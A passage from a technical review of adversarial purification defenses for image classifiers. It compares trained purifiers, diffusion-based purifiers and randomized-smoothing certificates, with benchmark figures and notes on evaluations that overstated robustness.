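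The accidental benefit has been small. FlowPure's accuracy under DiffHammer was about 1% or less whether it was trained on PGD or C&W, even where it had removed both attacks almost perfectly when they targeted only the classifier. When Li and colleagues tested the guided denoiser on MNIST with attacks computed through both the denoiser and the classifier, accuracy was 57.1% under FGSM, 1.3% under PGD and 0% under C&W.

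Collaert and colleagues accept that no purifier they tested is of practical use against an attacker with full access. But they argue that researchers should concentrate on attackers who don't know about the purifier, because real attackers often have little contact with the system beyond probing it. Against such attackers, a broad and regularly updated set of training attacks is reasonable. To defend against attacks computed through the purifier, Li and colleagues changed the training objective so that G minimizes the worst-case loss in the robustness formula above. Approximating this worst case requires computing new attacks on f∘G throughout training, as G changes.

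## Training the purifier against attacks on the whole pipeline (2020 to 2026)

To help purifiers withstand attacks on the whole pipeline, several groups have trained them on adversarial images generated by attacking the purifier and classifier together, which improves their robustness. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the most thoroughly tested purifier of this kind was 47.7% accurate under a full-gradient attack, whereas FlowPure was about 1% accurate under an attack through both networks. Adversarially trained classifiers are still much more accurate against the type of attack they were trained on, at up to 70.7%, but far less accurate against other types.

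### The min-max objective

The new objective replaces the average over a fixed list of attacks with a worst case:

minimize over G the average over images x of [ max J( G(x + δ), y ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so the defender approximates it with PGD or FGSM. In each training step, the defender first attacks f∘G with G and f fixed, then adjusts G's weights to lower the loss on the attacked images while f stays frozen.

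In the three-number example from the 2014 results, the classifier's score was a + 4b, and the purifier (a − b, kc, c) restored every FGSM image perfectly for any k. An attack on the whole pipeline, however, lowers the score of the clean image (1, 0, 0) to 1 − ε(2 + 4|k|), so the new objective pushes k to zero.

G can be more robust still if it can also change how it treats b. The purifier (a, 0, 0) fails only at ε = 1, and no model can do better, because the attacker can then turn both clean images into (0, 0, 0). But this purifier maps the FGSM image (1 − ε, −ε, 0) to (1 − ε, 0, 0), which isn't the original. The version with k = 0 restores FGSM images exactly, so it has a lower pixel loss on them, but it is half as robust.

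Mathematically, this is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, applied to a deeper network whose last layers can't change. Freezing f can't improve the best achievable result, since a defender who trains both networks can leave f unchanged. It need not make the result much worse either, because a powerful enough G could classify the image itself and then output a standard picture that f labels correctly. G would then be a robust classifier whose outputs are images. Most designers add loss terms that keep G's output close to the original photograph, partly so that the same purifier also works with other classifiers.

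### The Neural Representation Purifier

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, described their Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) as adversarial training in the input space. Their attack needs no labels. It takes the output F(x) of a middle layer of VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, and looks for an image x′ within the budget that changes this output as much as possible:

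maximize Δ(x, x′), the average absolute difference between F(x) and F(x′)

The attack starts from a noisy copy of x and then takes repeated gradient-sign steps, as PGD does. The formula doesn't use the label, so the perturbation can't give the purifier information about it. The images also transfer well. At ε = 16/255 they reduced an ordinary Inception v3's accuracy to 5.3%, while images from an attack on VGG-16 that combined momentum and diverse inputs reduced it to 14.7%. Against an Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training, the older VGG-16 attack was slightly stronger, leaving 53.7% accuracy rather than 58.0%.

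Training involves three networks. VGG-16 stays fixed, while the purifier G and a critic C, which plays the role of APE-GAN's discriminator, learn in alternation. The purifier minimizes

L_G = 1 · L_feat + 0.01 · L_pixel + 0.005 · L_critic

L_feat = Δ(x, G(x′)),  L_pixel = ‖G(x′) − x‖₂,  L_critic = −log s( C(G(x′)) − C(x) )

where s is the sigmoid function. The last term falls as the critic rates the cleaned image more realistic relative to the original. The loss thus combines HGD's comparison of features with APE-GAN's two terms. Unlike HGD, NRP has no direct connection from input to output, because Naseer and colleagues feared that one would carry adversarial noise through.

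They tested NRP on the transfer attacks that Dong and colleagues had used against HGD, made on four ordinary networks at ε = 16/255. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | HGD | APE-GAN | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.9% | 32.0% | 3.7% |
| FGSM, translation-invariant | 29.9% | 42.1% | 7.9% |
| Iterative with momentum | 38.6% | 44.6% | 10.1% |
| Iterative with momentum, translation-invariant | 73.3% | 69.3% | 27.8% |
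| Iterative with momentum and diverse inputs | 57.7% | 59.6% | 11.4% |
| Iterative with momentum and diverse inputs, translation-invariant | 82.6% | 74.5% | 31.9% |

NRP was not trained on any of these attacks. Versions trained on FGSM images or Gaussian noise did worse against the translation-invariant attacks. The same purifier also protected an object detector without retraining. A strong transferred attack reduced the detector's mean average precision, a standard score for finding and labeling objects, from 59.9 to 8.1, and NRP raised it to 50.3.

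But NRP doesn't follow the min-max objective above. Its attack uses VGG-16's gradients and leaves out the purifier, so the training images don't change as the purifier learns. This left open whether NRP withstands an attack through the purifier, and the tests in the paper don't answer that question.

In one test, the attacker trained a private copy of NRP, placed it in front of a ResNet-152 and attacked the pair using BPDA's approximate gradients. The resulting images fooled the protected Inception-ResNet v2 16.1% or 18.8% of the time, depending on the copy's design. The same attack on the ResNet-152 alone produced images that fooled the protected model 17.8% of the time. The attacker gained almost nothing from knowing about the defense, which suggests that the attack was poorly suited to exploiting that knowledge. BPDA was unnecessary because NRP is differentiable, so the attacker could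 have used exact gradients.

The paper's white-box test has the same weakness. The paper reports 63.0% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 16/255, compared with 55.7% for an adversarially trained ResNet-152 from Xie and colleagues. The attack used ten steps, random target classes and BPDA, and the defense added random noise before purifying. This version of the defense was 73.5% accurate on clean images, almost five points below the unprotected classifier.

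Later transfer attacks were also more effective. In *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022) trained small autoencoders on 20 or fewer unlabeled images, then perturbed images to disrupt the autoencoders' reconstructions. Three members of the team had worked on NRP. The perturbed images lowered the accuracy of NRP-protected classifiers more than an earlier attack of the same kind did, though the paper reports these results only as graphs. The perturbation budgets were also larger, at about 20/255 or more.

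### The robustness degradation effect

Uesato and colleagues could not tell whether HGD made a classifier easier to attack, because their undefended classifier already had 0% accuracy under attack. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) solved this problem by putting purifiers in front of adversarially trained classifiers, which keep some accuracy under white-box attack. Adding the purifiers removed much of that accuracy, and they named this loss the robustness degradation effect.

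The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under 40-step PGD, with gradients computed through both networks. The three classifiers differ only in their adversarial training method. MMA and MART are later variants of Mądry and colleagues' method. The last two rows show Zhou's own purifier, JATP.

| Purifier | Clean images, Mądry's method | PGD, Mądry's method | PGD, MMA | PGD, MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
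| None | 82.4% | 43.3% | 43.6% | 48.5% |
| APE-GAN's generator | 82.5% | 27.4% | 29.0% | 34.3% |
| HGD | 82.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 11.0% |
| NRP | 82.4% | 13.7% | 16.6% | 21.3% |
| JATP | 83.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 46.8% |
| JATP, trained together with a classifier | 82.5% | 43.9% | 42.8% | 48.3% |

Adding HGD reduced the first classifier's accuracy under attack by more than four fifths but barely changed its accuracy on clean images. Adding a smaller version of NRP for CIFAR-10 reduced its accuracy under attack by about two thirds.

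Zhou and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that the training images are static, because they depend only on the target classifier. To test this, they retrained HGD and APE-GAN's generator on adversarial images computed through the whole pipeline, keeping each method's original loss. White-box accuracy rose for both but stayed below that of the classifier without a purifier.

They attribute the rest to the loss, which trains the purifier to clean images but doesn't account for the risk that an attacker will mislead the purifier itself. The evidence for this second cause is less direct. The average L1 distance from the originals was 7.51 for attacked images and 18.68 for the purified versions. As with Carlini and Wagner's measurement of APE-GAN, some of that distance may be ordinary reconstruction error. A better clue is that robustness fell significantly when either of the terms in JATP's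 loss that address this risk was removed. The experiment did not test the new loss on the old static images, which would have isolated the second cause.

JATP, short for joint adversarial training based pre-processing, changes both the images and the loss. The attack maximizes the change in a middle layer of the classifier, as in NRP, but sends the image through the current purifier first. The purifier then minimizes

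L_G = L_class + 5 · (1 − p_y(x)) · L_feat + 3 · L_pixel

L_class = −log p_y(x′) − log( 1 − p_w(x′) )

Here p_y is the probability that the pipeline gives the correct class, and p_w is the highest probability it gives any wrong class. L_feat compares the classifier's features for the attacked and clean images after both have passed through the purifier. It is weighted by 1 − p_y(x), so it counts most for clean images whose correct class gets a low probability. L_pixel mainly helps the purifier transfer to other classifiers.

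The table confirms that JATP removes most of the damage on three classifiers it had not trained with, but shows no added protection. Across these classifiers and three white-box attacks, JATP scored below the bare classifier in all nine cases, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. Under AutoAttack, JATP and the classifier it had trained with scored 43.3%, compared with 44.1% for that classifier alone. When the purifier was trained jointly with a classifier and then moved to the other three, it beat the bare classifier in four of the nine cases, by less than a point. Adding JATP to an adversarially trained classifier would raise clean accuracy by roughly a point and slightly reduce robustness to white-box attacks.

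### Training that hides gradients

The min-max objective is meant to produce low loss on every allowed image, but training measures the loss only on the images that PGD finds. A purifier can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by making its gradients so misleading that PGD fails to find high-loss images.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found a simple way to produce the second outcome. They placed DnCNN, a standard denoiser with a direct connection from input to output, in front of a frozen classifier and trained the denoiser on the plain min-max objective for at most one epoch, with a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. The pipeline kept the classifier's accuracy on clean images and lost only a few points under 50-step PGD with five restarts. This happened in every test, across several classifier designs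 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

A variant of BPDA fooled the models almost 100% of the time, so none of that robustness was real. The short, gentle training probably leaves the denoiser's output close to its input, so an attacker who ignores the denoiser's gradient still gets a useful direction. BPDA was much stronger against these models than an attack using the true gradient. A sound test of an adversarially trained purifier therefore needs both kinds of attack.

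AutoAttack's gradient-free attack partly exposed the problem, but Boytsov and colleagues defeated that attack too by choosing at random among three such models for each prediction. On CIFAR-10, such an ensemble built on adversarially trained classifiers was 90.8% accurate under AutoAttack and 18.2% accurate under an attack designed specifically against it.

JATP passed a check of this sort, since Zhou and colleagues also ran PGD with BPDA, which fooled JATP less often than it fooled the older purifiers. They trained JATP for 30 epochs with a starting learning rate of 0.01, which is very different from the recipe that hides gradients.

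### AToP

More recent work takes a generative model already trained on clean images and fine-tunes it against attacks. In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) first damage the image at random, so the purifier must rebuild part of it. Their best version adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 and blanks out a quarter of the image in small patches. A GAN then reconstructs the image, and a frozen classifier labels it.

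Fine-tuning adds 0.1 times the classification loss on attacked images to the GAN's original loss. Lin and colleagues make these images with FGSM, a single-step attack, to save time. The purifier may reproduce some of the perturbation as long as the classifier still gives the right label.

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 from 59.6% to 72.9% with a GAN-based purifier and from 44.7% to 59.2% with an autoencoder-based one. Accuracy on clean images was 90.6% with the fine-tuned GAN.

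A separate test with a smaller classifier shows how much the random damage contributes. The attack was BPDA with the purifier's gradient set to 1, so it did not use the full gradient.

| Random damage | Fine-tuned | Clean images | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing patches | No | 93.4% | 16.6% | 0.0% |
| Missing patches | Yes | 93.4% | 92.0% | 36.7% |
| Noise and missing patches | No | 84.2% | 55.1% | 70.9% |
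| Noise and missing patches | Yes | 90.0% | 89.8% | 84.6% |

With missing patches alone, the fine-tuned purifier was almost perfect against FGSM, the attack it had trained on, but much weaker against PGD. Adding noise without fine-tuning helped more against PGD than fine-tuning without noise. With noise added, fine-tuning added another 14 points and recovered most of the clean accuracy lost to the noise.

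The absolute figures are probably too high. Lin and colleagues compare AToP with DiffPure, a diffusion purifier that never trains on attacks. With a larger classifier, their table lists 76.4% accuracy under AutoAttack for AToP and 71.3% for DiffPure. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) retested DiffPure using 200 steps of PGD with full gradients, averaged over 20 random runs per step, and its accuracy fell from 71.3% to 45.8%. Under BPDA, it had been 81.4%. AToP's purifier is a different kind of network, so its accuracy may not be overstated by the same amount, but its lead comes from a comparison that overstated DiffPure's accuracy by about 25 points.

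### The adversarial diffusion bridge model

Li and colleagues used their stronger test to evaluate a purifier of their own, the adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM). DiffPure mixes Gaussian noise into the submitted image and has a diffusion model remove it, in the hope that the attack disappears along with the noise. ADBM fine-tunes the diffusion model to remove the attack as well. If n is the added noise, δ the perturbation and x_t the noisy image at noise level t, the two training losses are

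ordinary diffusion model: ‖ n − D(x_t, t) ‖²

ADBM: ‖ n + c_t · δ − D(x_t, t) ‖²

The network D now has to predict both the noise and a copy of the attack δ scaled by c_t, which shrinks to zero as the noise level falls. The input x_t also contains a share of δ that shrinks in the same way.

Li and colleagues find δ by running three steps of PGD through a one-step version of the purifier and the frozen classifier. They fix the random noise and the noise level during each training step, so the attack works on a single function and doesn't need to average over random draws. The min-max objective uses the same loss for the attack and the purifier, but here the attack maximizes the classification loss and the purifier minimizes a reconstruction loss.

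With both choices, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.5% under white-box attacks limited by three different distance measures. It fell to 50.1% when the training attack targeted the diffusion model's loss instead of the classifier's, and to 50.2% when either source of randomness was left to vary. DiffPure scored 49.1%.

The paper also proves that the expected squared distance between the purified image and the original is at most a constant times the training loss. This bound is small only for attacks on which the loss is small, so it offers limited assurance against an attacker who searches for one that makes the loss large.

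*AMRM-Pure*, the 2026 purifier mentioned earlier for its results across different distances, takes a shortcut. Its fine-tuned version starts with a set of attacks computed through the purifier and classifier, then adjusts the purifier to lower the classification loss on that set. As the paper describes it, all the attacks are computed before fine-tuning begins, so they use the gradients of the purifier as it was before it changed.

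### Compared with adversarial training

Li and colleagues compared ADBM with adversarially trained classifiers. ADBM and the classifiers had trained only on L∞ attacks, so the L1 and L2 attacks were new to them. They tested the classifiers with AutoAttack, the usual test for adversarial training, and the purifiers with full-gradient PGD, which had lowered DiffPure's accuracy more than AutoAttack did. The classifier in the first CIFAR-10 row had also trained on about 50 million generated images.

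| Dataset | Defense | Clean images | L∞ | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Adversarial training | 79.5% | 50.3% | 3.9% | 23.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | DiffPure | 77.3% | 22.2% | 55.5% | 58.4% |
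| ImageNet, 100 classes | ADBM | 79.5% | 25.2% | 58.6% | 61.3% |

Against that attack, the adversarially trained classifiers led ADBM by 23 points on CIFAR-10 (L∞ budget 8/255) and 25 points on ImageNet (4/255). Freezing the classifier could explain the gap, but so could differences in training data, architecture and loss.

ADBM's large lead on the other two distances comes more from the diffusion model than from the fine-tuning, because DiffPure has most of that lead without the fine-tuning. A classifier can also train on several types of attack, but it then loses accuracy against some of them. In figures that Lin and colleagues cite, a ResNet-50 trained only on L∞ attacks was 49.0% accurate under L∞ and 19.2% under L2. Training on three types of attack lowered the L∞ accuracy to 25.7% and raised the L2 accuracy to 30.5%.

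ADBM's fine-tuning made little difference against attackers without access to gradients. ADBM was 90% to 92% accurate on CIFAR-10 under three query attacks and one transfer attack, and DiffPure was within about a point of it on each attack. The best adversarially trained classifier ranged from 76% to 90%. However, the images for the transfer attack were made against the classifier alone, so the test doesn't cover attackers who train a similar purifier.

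The practical case for a purifier is stronger. ADBM needed 30,000 fine-tuning steps, about a tenth of the diffusion model's original training, on four GPUs. NRP took 28 hours on four GPUs, about a sixtieth of the GPU time that Xie and colleagues needed for their ResNet-152, although NRP's robustness against attacks using full gradients was poor. Training time also depends heavily on the type of purifier. Lin and colleagues found that generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 62 seconds with their GAN and 144 minutes with a diffusion model.

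A purifier can also protect classifiers it wasn't trained with. Li and colleagues tested an ADBM purifier on a smaller classifier from the same family as the one it was trained with. It averaged 52.9% under the three white-box attacks, compared with 53.1% for a purifier trained for the smaller classifier. On a vision transformer, which has a very different design, the transferred purifier averaged 43.2%, compared with 45.1% for one trained for the transformer and 39.5% for DiffPure.

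The purifier adds computation to every prediction. ADBM's purifier has 104 million parameters, on top of the classifier's 267 million. Processing a CIFAR-10 image on one GPU takes about a quarter of a second with five denoising steps, or 0.06 seconds with one. Using one step instead of five lowers average accuracy under white-box attacks only from 53.5% to 52.8%.

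## Denoisers trained on random noise, with and without guarantees (2020 to 2026)

A purifier trained on attacks, even attacks on the whole pipeline, learns only from images that an attack algorithm found. The defender can instead train the denoiser on random noise and add the same kind of noise to every incoming image. Repeating this many times per image and taking a majority vote of the classifier's predictions gives a mathematical guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. On ImageNet, certified accuracy has reached 74%, but only for very small perturbations. DiffPure, which adds noise without a vote, seemed to withstand much larger perturbations until attackers computed accurate gradients through it.

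### Noise, denoise, vote

The guarantee comes from randomized smoothing. Earlier researchers had proved weaker versions of it before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one. With a denoiser G in front of a classifier f, the procedure is:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the submitted image.
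2. Clean the noisy copy with G.
3. Classify the cleaned copy with f.
4. Repeat many times and return the most frequent label.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and q the probability of the runner-up. The vote then returns the same label for every perturbation whose L2 length is below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23. Because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, the defender estimates it from samples, then uses a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence as p and one minus that limit as q. The formula then shortens to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

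Suppose σ is 0.5 and 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies are classified as "panda". The lower limit for p is about 0.89, so R is 0.5 × 1.23, or about 0.61. If the lower limit is 0.5 or less, the procedure abstains.

### Why the guarantee covers white-box attacks

The attacker chooses the perturbation δ before the defender draws the noise. Noisy copies of x and noisy copies of x + δ form two clouds of points with slightly different centers. If δ is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap so much that a pipeline can't give most of the first cloud one label and most of the second another.

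To make this exact, Cohen and colleagues worked out which of all possible functions with a given p would do worst on the shifted cloud. It is one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and it still returns the winning label with probability

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

In the panda example, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves at least 73% of the votes for "panda" on average, and this minimum falls to one half only when the length reaches 0.61.

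The proof assumes nothing about the function and covers the worst case, so it holds even if the attacker has all the weights of G and f, and even if G amplifies perturbations or hides its gradients. A bad denoiser lowers p, which shrinks the radius or causes an abstention, but it doesn't make the certificate false. In the three-number example from the 2014 results, the purifier (a − b, 2c, c) turns noise in c into large swings of the score, which lowers p. With exact probabilities, its certified radius is 1/√66 ≈ 0.12, the same as the length of the smallest successful attack, so the certificate is still true. Cohen and colleagues proved that the formula is exact for linear classifiers with two classes.

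The denoiser also no longer has to recognize an attack. On a 224 × 224-pixel color photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 length of about 194, while the certificate in the example covers perturbations up to 0.61. Gu and Rigazio's 2014 autoencoder, also trained on noise, had no such guarantee because they didn't add noise to the images they classified or take a vote.

### Denoised smoothing and its debt to HGD

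Ordinary classifiers do badly on heavily noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noise from the start. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier alone and trained a denoiser for each noise level instead. They compared two losses, where n is the random noise and F gives the classifier's probabilities:

pixel loss: ‖ G(x + n) − x ‖₂²

stability loss: cross-entropy between F(G(x + n)) and the label f(x)

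The pixel loss is close to that of the pixel-guided alternative to HGD. The stability loss, like HGD's, is computed through the frozen classifier. Its target is the classifier's response to the clean image, so training requires no human labels. This loss is less strict than that of the logits-guided HGD, which had to reproduce every class score, because only the top-scoring label has to match. Salman and colleagues also tried the true label as the target, as in the class-label-guided HGD, and got about the same results. The main difference from HGD is that the denoiser receives an image with random noise instead of an attacked image.

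Guidance from the classifier helped here too. On CIFAR-10, denoisers trained from scratch on the stability loss gave higher certified accuracy than those trained on pixel error. On ImageNet, where training from scratch took too much compute, fine-tuning a pixel-trained denoiser on the stability loss worked better than using it unchanged. The guided denoisers also left strange artifacts in the images, much as HGD had added texture.

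Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that get the correct label with a certified radius of at least r. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 gave 4% certified accuracy, and adding the denoiser raised this to 33%. A denoiser trained with other classifiers instead of the ResNet-50 still reached 31%. Salman and colleagues also used such denoisers on four commercial image-recognition services whose models they could not inspect, and certified more images than without one. They could afford only 100 noisy copies per image, which at σ = 0.25 limits the radius to about 0.38 even if all the copies get the same label.

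One of their denoisers was DnCNN, the design that Boytsov and colleagues later used to build pipelines that looked robust but weren't. Misleading gradients can't inflate a certified robustness figure, because certification doesn't run an attack.

### Diffusion models as the denoiser

Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise at many levels. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues put an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier, without training either further. They rescaled each noisy image to match the diffusion model's noise schedule, ran the diffusion model once, and classified its estimate of the clean image.

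The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with accuracy on clean images in brackets. Each entry uses the noise level that worked best at that radius.

| Defense | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, classifier trained on noise | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Salman and colleagues, trained denoiser | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | | |
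| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion model | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, diffusion model and fine-tuned classifier | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) | 29% (68%) |

Some of the jump from 33% to 71.1% came from the 2022 pipeline's far stronger classifier, which was 88.6% accurate on clean photographs. The 2022 paper separates the classifier's effect from the denoiser's on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.5, Salman and colleagues had certified 41% with their own denoiser. The 2022 paper's diffusion model certified 55.7% with a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, and 63.0% with a larger one pretrained on more images.

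Part of the diffusion model's advantage comes from learning many noise levels at once. When Carlini and colleagues trained a denoiser only on noise with σ = 0.25, a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labeled 79.0% of the cleaned images at that level but only 16.2% at σ = 0.5. The denoiser overfit as severely as Defense-VAE, but this does little harm because the defender chooses the noise. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that level and 72.3% with one trained on the diffusion model's full range.

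Running the model once also worked better than the usual chain of many random steps. The chain produces sharper pictures, but it adds false details that sometimes belong to another class. A newer sampler that adds no noise between steps beat the single pass, but it needs 35 runs of the model per image.

The last row of the table comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, by Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025). The diffusion model never estimates the noise perfectly, so the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on. To address this, they use a method similar to adversarial training. They adjust the random noise by gradient steps until the cleaned image is hard to classify, then fine-tune the classifier on that image. They keep the denoiser fixed, whereas purifiers usually combine a trained denoiser with a fixed classifier.

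They call their results state of the art, but they tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so the 74% figure is uncertain by about nine points either way. Their lead over the 2022 figure at radius 0.5 is well within that margin, though their leads at 1.0 and 3.0 are larger. On CIFAR-10 they certified 54.6% of images at a radius of 0.75. That radius is slightly larger than 0.72, the average distance at which Carlini and Wagner had broken APE-GAN on every image they tried.

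Defenses built on diffusion models still led on ImageNet in May 2026. The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) beat every certified defense in the paper's comparison except the diffusion-based ones, and it ran 9 to 12 times faster than those.

### DiffPure and the search for accurate gradients

In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, which classifies a single purified copy of the image instead of taking a vote. It reached 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, and 40.9% on ImageNet at 4/255 with a ResNet-50. Both figures were higher than those of the adversarially trained classifiers it was compared with.

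Two theorems supported the design, but neither is a certificate. The first shows that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, but not that any particular image gets the right label after denoising. The second gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. That bound is the length of the perturbation plus two other terms, so it can't show that purification brings an attacked image any closer to the original.

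The evidence was experimental and depended on gradients that are hard to compute. DiffPure denoises in many steps, so Nie and colleagues saved memory by using the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation but is only as accurate as its numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead computed the attacker's gradients by backpropagating directly through fewer, larger denoising steps. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for DiffPure and two similar purifiers.

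| Purifier | Earlier attack | Accuracy, earlier attack | Accuracy, direct backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | PGD with adjoint gradients | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |

Even these gradients were approximate because the attacker's chain was shorter than the defender's. When Li and colleagues computed full gradients, DiffPure scored as low as 41.0% with some sampling settings, compared with the 45.8% reported earlier.

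Researchers later changed how they counted successful attacks as well. DiffPure gives a different output each time, but most evaluations had purified the final adversarial image only once. An attacker can resubmit the same image, and one that fools the system on 20% of tries has an 89% chance of fooling it at least once in ten tries. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that a single test understates this risk, and that averaging gradients over many random purifications can weaken an attack.

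Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, agreed about repeated tries but found errors in all the earlier gradient code, including DiffHammer's. With corrected gradients and repeated tries, robust accuracy dropped below 17.19%, and attacks using DiffHammer's special techniques were less effective than those using plain gradient steps. They argue that an attack with accurate gradients steers the diffusion model itself into producing misleading images. Carlini and Wagner reached a similar conclusion about APE-GAN's generator in 2017.

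Randomness accounts for much of DiffPure's apparent strength. In Nie's experiments, a version with no randomness in the denoising steps scored 39.9% instead of 70.6%. Liu and Wei froze all the randomness in their tests and got the far lower figures reported earlier. Some of the benefit is real if the defender uses the randomness properly. Kassis and colleagues found that a majority vote over several purified copies restored part of the robustness against attacks with a fixed budget. They then reduced the vote's accuracy to about zero with smooth perturbations that change neighboring pixels together. Those perturbations don't keep to the usual budgets, so the result isn't comparable with the figures at 8/255.

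Both defenses use the same kind of denoiser, but none of this contradicts the certificates. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74, while the certified results above for that dataset cover radii of 0.5 and 0.75.

### What a certificate costs

The small certified radius is the most serious limit. On a 224 × 224 photograph, a radius of 0.5 covers a shift of only 0.33/255 if the attacker changes every pixel value by the same amount. Fully protecting against the 4/255 changes that Athalye and Carlini used against HGD would take a radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the table. Kassis and colleagues' main objections to certified purifiers are the number of samples they need and this small radius, because many changes beyond it are still imperceptible.

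More noise gives larger radii but destroys detail. The classifier in the 2022 pipeline was 88.6% accurate on clean photographs, but its accuracy fell to 82.8% with σ = 0.25, 77.1% with 0.5 and 60.0% with 1.0. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), this trade-off remains steep even with diffusion denoisers.

The guarantee is also limited by the distance measure. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the defender knows only the vote probabilities, Gaussian noise certifies all perturbations within an L2 radius and no others. Other kinds of noise suit other distances, such as uniform noise for L1, and the denoiser then has to learn to remove that noise instead.

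Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph using 100,000 noisy copies. The 2022 pipeline processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, so the 100,000 copies behind each certificate took about two minutes. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, Cohen's classifier took 0.15 seconds per photograph, but it abstained on 12% of the photographs, and an attacker can raise that rate by making the vote closer.

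*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula for how noise spreads through the network, which speeds up certification nearly tenfold. Each certificate from ordinary smoothing also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes even that as too high for security-critical uses and builds classifiers with deterministic guarantees, without using noise or a denoiser.
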